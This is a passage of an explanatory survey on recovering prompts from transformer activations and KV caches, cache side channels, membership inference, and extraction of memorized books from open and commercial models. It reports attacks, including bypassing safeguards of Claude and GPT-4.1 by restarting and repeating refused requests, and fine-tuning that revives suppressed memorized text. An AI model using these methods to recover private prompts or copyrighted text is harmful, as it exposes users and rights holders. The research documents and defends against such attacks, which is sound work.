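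Two different prompts can still produce the same internal states if someone deliberately builds the model that way, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also requires the MLP to use a smooth activation function. Most current models do, but the proof doesn't cover the original transformer's ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

### Collision tests and the limits of precision

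Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six models by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code. They found no collisions among the roughly 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while a distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each. In Gemma-3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Neither test focused on what may be the hardest case, two long prompts that differ in one early word.

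The theorem assumes weights and activations with unlimited precision, which no computer has. The final activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than activation values. Some of those prompts must share an activation, though most of them would be random strings that nobody would write.

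Coarser rounding makes collisions more likely. If a server rounds each of the d numbers in an activation to a multiple of δ, each number moves by at most δ/2 and the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Two activations can therefore round to the same vector only if they were at most √d · δ apart. For the pair 0.62 apart, with d = 4,096, any δ below about 0.0097 keeps them distinct.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, derived this bound and tested it on a sample of up to 100,000 texts. Rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions. Rounding them to 4 bits caused 1,713 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Each layer had a single rounding scale, which one extreme value can make very coarse, so a more careful method might do better. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the weights in 4 bits, but the model then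 still computes its activations at higher precision.

### Recovering the text token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also built a reconstruction algorithm, SIPIT. Because of the causal mask, it can work from left to right, one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b":

1. Run the model on a, b and c separately and compare the results with the stored activation at position 1. Only a matches.
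2. Run it on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compare the results with the stored activation at position 2. Only "a b" matches.

This takes at most 6 comparisons, while there are 9 possible two-token prompts. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the method needs at most 100 × 50,000 = 5 million comparisons, while there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts.

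SIPIT rarely comes near the worst case, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average to recover, whereas trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

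The algorithm needs the weights and the activations at every position in one layer. With only the last position's activation, it can't check partial guesses. The theorem implies that only one prompt produces that activation, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of finding that prompt efficiently to future work. If the prompt is long and activations are stored as 16-bit numbers, the last activation may not contain enough information to identify the prompt. Activations at every position avoid this problem because each one only has to identify one new token.

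### A distinct state may contain information the model can't use

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find something in the last activation, the information is still there. This is true with unlimited precision, but the model may be unable to use it. The theorem also applies to untrained models with random weights, which give every prompt its own activation but can't answer any question about it.

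Two activations in a trained model may differ too little to noticeably affect its output. Changing one word on the first page of a long contract might shift the last activation only slightly and leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged. In von Strauss's tests, which went up to 512 tokens, the activations that were hardest to separate moved less per changed token as prompts got longer. A sentence in a long document can therefore have little effect on a model's output even if the last activation would, in principle, identify the whole text.

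Because activations can contain information that a model doesn't use, researchers still need ablation or patching to show that it uses a particular piece. For the same reason, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language may only be restating the prompt.

### Where reconstruction fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method on GPT-2 Small. It adjusts a continuous vector until the model reproduces the stored activation, then looks for a real token nearby. These are the results for ten-token prompts:

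| Search | Source of prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 10.0% |
| Fast | Web pages | 35.0% |
| Standard | Web pages | 66.9% |
| Most thorough | Web pages | 97.5% |

In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the most thorough search recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds. Most of the search's errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, numbers and technical terms have fewer close neighbors, so the sensitive parts of a prompt may be the easiest to recover. But Słowikowski and Majewski mainly report the number of errors for each kind of token, and common words would have more errors even if every token were equally hard to recover, because they appear more often.

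Someone without the original prompt can also check whether a reconstruction is correct by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the stored ones. The two match almost perfectly if every token is right, but a wrong token makes the total error about ten billion times larger.

Longer prompts are harder to recover exactly. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) used activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B to reconstruct a 4,112-token medical question with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. None of their long reconstructions for this model was perfect, but typical errors, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", do little to protect a patient whose symptoms are still readable. With Qwen2.5-Coder, they recovered about half of the long programming prompts exactly.

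A separate model trained to translate activations into text can also recover some prompts without access to the original model's weights. It recovered 61% of short prompts exactly when they were similar to its training examples. It did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and it sometimes left out whole sentences.

### Inferring a prompt from the reply

A reply usually contains much less information about the prompt than the activations do, and many prompts can lead to the same reply. If a model answers "2", the question could have been "1+1" or "3-1". Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, give this example as a case their method can't resolve. They trained a model to infer prompts from the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from a single reply. It recovered only 0.4% of system prompts,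 the hidden instructions written by the company that deploys a model, from eight replies.

The meaning was much easier to recover than the wording. GPT-4o scored the reconstructed user prompts 74 out of 100 and the system prompts 94, perhaps because each system prompt was reconstructed from eight replies and each user prompt from only one. If a company hides its instructions to protect a business idea, others may therefore still learn the idea without recovering the exact text.

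In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) report better results without access to the weights. They trained a model from scratch to predict text backwards, using text generated by the target model, then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts. Given one reply, it scored 65% on "exact match" for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B and 17% for Llama-2 7B.

These scores can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, although Suhail and colleagues define them that way. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of perfect recoveries. The average F1 was 64% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The scores probably give credit for partly correct prompts. The test also had only 100 prompts, from the same collection as the 400.

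### Stored caches and shared servers

Ordinary servers already keep the kind of data that reconstruction needs. The KV cache has entries for every token, and *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes external stores that keep these entries after the server process that computed them ends. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), services usually encrypt their communication with users but store and move the cache unencrypted.

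Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts from a single layer's cache. Their best method assumes that the attacker can also study caches from known prompts. The table shows how closely the reconstructed wording matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Cache from | Weights available | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
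| A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 0.868 | 0.122 | 0.479 |
| Llama-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Keeping the weights secret therefore helps against outsiders, but fine-tuning a public model gives only partial protection. Keeping them secret doesn't help against the company that runs the model, which has both the weights and the cache. Evicting part of the cache isn't a reliable defense either. Luo and colleagues report that the remaining entries often still reveal what the prompt was about.

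Sharing a cache between customers creates another risk, even if they can't read its contents. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes servers that look up entries by their tokens, regardless of who sent the original prompt. An unusually fast reply can then reveal that someone else used the same opening text. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical to exploit, because servers typically match blocks of 16 tokens and there are far too many possible blocks to guess. But if a prompt follows a known template and only a name or a diagnosis varies, there may be few possibilities to try. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) tests defenses against this kind of guessing.

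Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this leak, but the server then has to recompute the cache entries for text that many customers use. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing only the entries for non-sensitive tokens, but someone could still infer a secret from the words around it. Prompts can also leak through the hardware that runs a model, as *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describe.

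### "We only keep embeddings"

Deleting text but keeping its embeddings is not a dependable way to delete the information, whichever kind the company keeps. If it keeps input embeddings, anyone with the model's embedding table can look up the tokens. If it keeps activations for every token, SIPIT may recover the text. Search systems often store one vector for a whole passage. SIPIT can't handle such vectors, but Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work by Morris and colleagues that recovered text from them with a trained model.

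Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a model's weights are not personal data. That view concerned training data, so it doesn't settle whether activations computed from a user's prompt are personal data.

Adding noise to the activations is a poor defense, because the model needs the same information an attacker uses. When Dong and colleagues added enough noise to Llama-3's input embeddings to lower its score on a multiple-choice test below 40%, reconstruction worked almost as well as before. Rounding, randomly removing numbers and adding noise calibrated for differential privacy also failed to prevent reconstruction unless they badly damaged the model.

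Encryption that lets a model compute on data without decrypting it would give much stronger protection. But *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates that fully homomorphic encryption, the most complete form, makes a language model 10,000 to 100,000 times slower. A reply that normally takes 2 seconds would take from about 6 hours to more than 2 days.

Reversible scrambling adds far less overhead. Luo and colleagues' defense, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache with secret transformations without changing the model's results. It turned their own reconstructions into noise and usually increased response time by less than 1%, though attacks designed to defeat it could do better. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) similarly scrambles activations before sending them to untrusted chips, using a new secret transformation for each batch.

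Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the model's memory even from the company that operates the server. This protects a prompt only if everything computed from the prompt stays in that memory. Luo and colleagues point out that fast confidential computing systems move the KV cache out of the protected memory because it is too large, which gives the operator the data needed to reconstruct the prompt.

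## When does reproducing a text show that the model memorized it?

Most evidence about what a model kept from its training text comes from the text it generates, because training leaves nothing like the KV cache from which someone could reconstruct a document. This evidence is easy to misread. For example, a model given a passage and asked to repeat it will usually do so whether or not the passage was in its training data.

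In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its public training data and 3,000 newer entries. It reproduced 70.1% of the openings from the training data exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. The model was copying from its context, so its success is not evidence of what its weights contain.

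The same problem can be less obvious. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly looser criterion for success, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of the remark's words.

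### The standard test

Most researchers use a document's own text as the prompt. They take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), and only an exact match counts.

A finer measure is the generation probability, the chance that the model produces the whole continuation when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities:

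P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A single run of the model over the text gives all 50 probabilities. Because they are multiplied together, a small uncertainty about each token can make the whole continuation unlikely. If every token has a probability of 99%, the continuation has a probability of about 60%, but at 90% per token it has only 0.5%.

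Greedy decoding can miss text that the model often reproduces. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of one passage with a probability of 14.3%, or about once in seven attempts. But its greedy output is a slightly different version, with a probability of 14.8%, so a test that checks only the greedy output for an exact match misses the passage. When a third close variant is also counted, the probability of a near-verbatim copy is at least 35.8%.

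The total probability that a model will produce a near-verbatim copy is hard to compute because there are so many possible copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating the probability by sampling is also slow, since it takes about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 0.1% reliably.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use beam search instead. At each step, the program keeps the 20 likeliest partial continuations and extends each of them. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are within a few edits of the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-verbatim copy, because it leaves out copies that the search dropped. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B had at least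 a 0.1% probability of generating an exact copy. The share rose to 2.57% when near-verbatim copies counted too.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A generation probability doesn't show by itself whether the model memorized the text or could simply predict it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model can't have seen, which they call controls. For Wikipedia, they took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The test then works as follows:

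1. Fix the prompts, the scoring method and an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any scores.
2. Compute the score of every control, such as its generation probability.
3. Score the text under test (the candidate) in exactly the same way.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value from its rank among the N controls:

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

5. Claim memorization only if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

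This is called a conformal test. With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate passes if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. At most nine controls then score at least as high as the candidate, so its p-value is at most (1 + 9)/1,000, or 1%. A candidate that only ties with the tenth control has a p-value of at least 1.1% and fails.

The guarantee comes from symmetry, because an unseen candidate chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. But with 999 controls, the false-positive rate can't be set below 0.1%, because even a candidate that ranks first has a p-value of 1/1,000. The rate also applies to each text separately, so testing 5,000 unseen texts at 1% would produce about 50 false claims.

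If a prompt makes the model repeat any text, the controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold. The test therefore needs no rule against prompts that reveal the answer.

### Short matches are weak evidence

The table shows results for the base version of OLMo 2 32B with 50-token prompts. The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls support for greedy decoding. The last two rows use a false-positive rate of 0.1% and generation probabilities computed with the model sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

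| | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to claim memorization | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that bar, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A study of training text alone would have counted the full 7.54% match rate for short continuations as extraction, although the floor is about a quarter of that. With 50 tokens, the model reproduces far fewer passages, but nearly all the matches are good evidence of memorization. The probability needed to show memorization is also much lower, because unseen text of that length hardly ever gets a high probability. Longer continuations therefore reveal more memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer of them.

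The 0.04% floor comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control contained text from before the cutoff. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found 12 such passages among the 5,000 controls. This contamination raises the threshold for counting a passage as memorized, which hides real memorization. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, removing the 12 passages raised the share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

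A mismatch between the groups can cause the opposite error. Entries from 2024 may cover newer subjects that the model has learned less about, which would make them harder to predict than the older entries even if the model had memorized none of those. The threshold would then be too low, and the true false-positive rate would be higher than the stated one. Choosing good controls is therefore the weak point of the method, and the choice can't be checked mathematically.

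### Memorized, but out of reach

To measure how much of a particular book a model memorized, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. As a control for each, they used a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, from 2025. They moved through each book in small steps and computed the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it.

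The threshold was the highest probability in the control book, rounded up to a power of ten. The calculation excluded any older text the book quoted, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the control for *The Hunger Games*. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, which ordinary prose by the same author never reached. That number is less extreme than it looks, because a passage reaches it if every token has a probability of 38%.

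In *The Da Vinci Code*, passages above the bar made up 68.5% of the text. For *The Hunger Games* the share was 53.3%, and for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it was 31.3%. When the researchers raised each book's bar 100,000-fold, the shares were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. These figures don't come with a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book aren't independent samples, and each bar depends on a single control book. But *The Da Vinci Code* had the highest bar of the four, so its result doesn't depend on a control that set an unusually low bar.

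Much of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability p in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, it needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts, and 100,000 attempts are enough for any passage with a probability above about 0.00003. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

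With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim with 95% confidence, or 18.7% if up to five token edits were allowed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it meets the threshold and someone could realistically make the model produce it. The limit of 100,000 is their illustration, and someone who made more attempts could recover more. Each attempt also starts from the exact 50 tokens before the passage, so the person must already have that part of the book.

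Beam search, an alternative to random attempts, recovered 10.4% of the book exactly, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. This included 1.8% that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. But the search returned up to 800 continuations for each passage, and the researchers used the book to identify the right one. When they counted only the top continuation, the search recovered 6.1%.

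### Can a model complete a text it never saw?

Reproducing a text is unreliable evidence that a model memorized it, according to two studies from 2025. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could produce exactly when given the first half. They then removed every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the removed passages.

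This is probably because close copies remained. The researchers searched the data for a few randomly chosen passages that the new models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other standard text. A license notice dated 2013 may have thousands of copies dated 2014, so removing the 2013 version leaves almost everything the model needs to complete that notice.

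A stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, cut the share to about 1%. Most of the remaining cases were patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively composing a passage it hadn't seen in some form.

They also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They took recent texts, such as part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some, they kept only short pieces and replaced the rest with random tokens, and in others they changed the case of random letters. Models fine-tuned on these versions could complete the original, even though a search of the fine-tuning data for a long exact match would have found nothing.

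In *How much do language models memorize?*, the capacity study described earlier, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that producing a string doesn't prove that the model stored it. For example, a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it never saw. They also trained models on deduplicated text. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that the models could complete fell until it was almost the same as for unseen test passages. They concluded that all the successful completions at that point came from generalization.

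Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as training text, since the model has seen its content. Neither study removed near-duplicates from the passages it treated as unseen, so some of the supposed generalization may be memorization. They also argue that the failure of one procedure is not evidence against claims that pass a matched comparison under another.

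The reply is convincing for Liu and colleagues' removed passages, most of which the model had probably seen in slightly different form. It is less convincing against Morris and colleagues, who compared training passages with unseen ones, much as a matched comparison requires. If a model reproduces both groups equally well, the conformal test gives no evidence of memorization either. But their result is for small models and text without duplicates, while real training data contain many popular passages that are repeated often.

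The two sides are partly answering different questions. Completing a long, distinctive passage is good evidence that the model learned it from some copy, but it can't show that a particular file was in the training data, since the model could have learned the passage from another copy.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below some cutoff. A refinement called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

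Many of the promising early tests of these methods compared older texts from the training data with texts written after the cutoff. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites work by Meeus and colleagues showing that a simple classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by their words, without using the model. A mention of a recent election, for instance, shows that a text is new. When Duan and colleagues took both groups from the same collection, most methods did little better than guessing.

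The methods also do little to improve extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues had a model write 20 continuations of each prompt, then used membership scores to pick the one most likely to come from the training data. Picking with the best scores worked only marginally better than picking the continuation with the highest probability, and some scores gave worse results.

One of the strongest methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares models instead of texts. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and measures how each group scores on it. The test statistic is

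Λ = (probability of the observed score if the text was in training) / (probability of that score if it was not)

Suppose the loss on a text averages 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed and the model under test has a loss of 2.0, the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4, which favors membership but is far from proof.

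Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUROC stayed below 0.7. LiRA also relies on reference models, and almost no one could afford to train dozens of them at the size of today's leading systems.

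Even these results may overstate how well such tests work in practice. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that LiRA's precision drops substantially when models are trained to avoid overfitting and few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data, and a test flags 10% of those and 1% of the rest. It then flags 10 training texts and 99 others, so more than 90% of the texts it flags were not in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues recommend using LiRA to rank texts by risk, because its ranking is more reliable than its classification of individual texts.

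Larger training sets make it harder to tell whether a text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to the simple loss test's results and used it to predict results for bigger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test's F1 score was 0.96 after training on 19 million sequences and 0.55 after training on 171 million, where 0.5 is chance. The formula predicts that the loss test fails on the average text for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900.

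That prediction is about averages, but a small share of texts have unusually high scores. The conformal test succeeds because it makes claims only about those texts. It is also a form of membership inference, but it compares many texts under one model, so it needs no retraining. Its Wikipedia controls are newer than the candidate texts, so the difference in dates that misled the early studies could also affect its results.

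### Why a failed test does not show absence

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a text wasn't used in training. All 5,000 of the older Wikipedia passages were in OLMo's training data, but about 97% of them fell below the threshold for 50-token continuations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, but only one of its passages scored above the control book.

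A model may also fail to reproduce a memorized text because of how it is tested. When it samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, a continuation has zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside that list, even if the model has memorized the rest. A longer or different prompt might also elicit text that a 50-token prompt doesn't.

A model may retain a detectable trace of text it can't reproduce. In some of Morris and colleagues' small models, the loss test identified training passages with an F1 score of 0.97, although the models couldn't complete any of them from the first half. A model can also learn a fact from a document without memorizing the wording, so it may still reveal what a private letter said even when every test for the letter's text has failed.

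## How much training text has been extracted from models?

Researchers have recovered a few famous books almost in full from language models, but little or nothing of most other books they tried. These results are lower bounds on what a model memorized, because a different prompt might recover more.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which occurred in only one training document. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues published a study of what makes extraction easier. Its main result, as summarized by Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, was that larger models reproduced more of their training text, and any model reproduced more of the text it had seen repeatedly. Longer prompts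 also made extraction easier.

Nasr and colleagues then tested a deployed chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. In 2023, they got past its safeguards and recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, so the researchers counted only output that matched at least 50 tokens in a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or about two pages, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

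### Books from open-weight models

Average extraction rates are a poor guide to how much of any particular book can be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. Half were a random sample, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

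They repeated the standard 50-token test about every ten characters through each book. A continuation counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. Their measure for a whole book was

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation / characters in the book

If a text has 1,000 characters, and two extracted continuations span characters 101–300 and 251–400, the coverage is 30%, because the overlap counts once. The table shows the coverage for two books when the required probability is higher than 0.1%:

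| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. In coverage, most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, most had a coverage below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, an Understanding AI article about the first version of the study, reports that Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had expected about one or two percent for *Harry Potter* too.

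Coverage can also be low because the prompts were too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For a novel from 2025, which Llama couldn't have seen, coverage stayed at zero even with longer prompts, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotes.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter*, starting with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Llama 3.1 70B continued from its own output and produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading to make it continue. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

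### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They selected mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well, so their results are weak evidence about books in general. Each run began with a sentence or two from the start of the book, and the model generated all the text after that.

They measured near-verbatim recall:

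recall = words in long matching blocks / words in the book

The software joined matches separated by only a few differing words, then discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words. It also required the blocks to be in the same order as in the book. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Recall | Longest block | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
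| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Some of these results, including all those from Claude and GPT-4.1, required bypassing safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the book.

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. Most other combinations of model and book gave 10% or less of the book's text. None of the models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012.

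Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1's score is particularly misleading as a measure of memorization, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter but produced more text when the researchers started again at each later chapter and repeated refused requests. Even 4.0% of the book is about 3,200 words.

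Recall also excludes text that retells a book in new words, although copyright can cover that kind of copying too. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output followed the opening scene closely and used the same characters.

All four models date from the first half of 2025. When Ahmed and colleagues checked that December, three months after notifying the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since replaced these models several times, so the 2025 results don't show how much of a book the current models would reproduce.

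### What makes a text easy to extract

The more popular a book is, the more of its text can usually be extracted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.704 between how much of a book could be extracted and how many ratings it had on Goodreads, across 81 books. Popularity probably matters because reviews, fan sites and collections of quotes repeat lines from popular books. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorized the same two regions of the novel *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotes that are widely duplicated online.

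It is hard to tell whether a model learned a passage from such copies or from the complete book. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of those with more than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, so copies on the web could account for most of these passages. They take the lack of exact matches as evidence that companies trained on whole books. They also cite the presence of 80 of the 81 books in known pirated collections, which makes such training plausible but doesn't prove it.

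Larger models usually memorize more, but size doesn't reliably predict how much of a particular book a model has memorized. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also memorized more than older ones of about the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices, which may include how often the model was trained on each text.

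Fine-tuning can make memorized text much easier to extract. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced up to 92.0% of a book by their measure. After Meta's instruction tuning, the figure was 10.5–24.5%, depending on the book. Further fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami raised it to 49.7–80.3%. The tested books were by other authors, so the fine-tuning data can't have supplied their text. Evidently, instruction tuning had made the model less likely to output these books but hadn't removed them from the weights.

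GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 responded similarly to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories had little effect. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues think that training on familiar text again reactivates other memorized text. A simpler possibility is that published novels resemble the tested books more than machine-written stories do.

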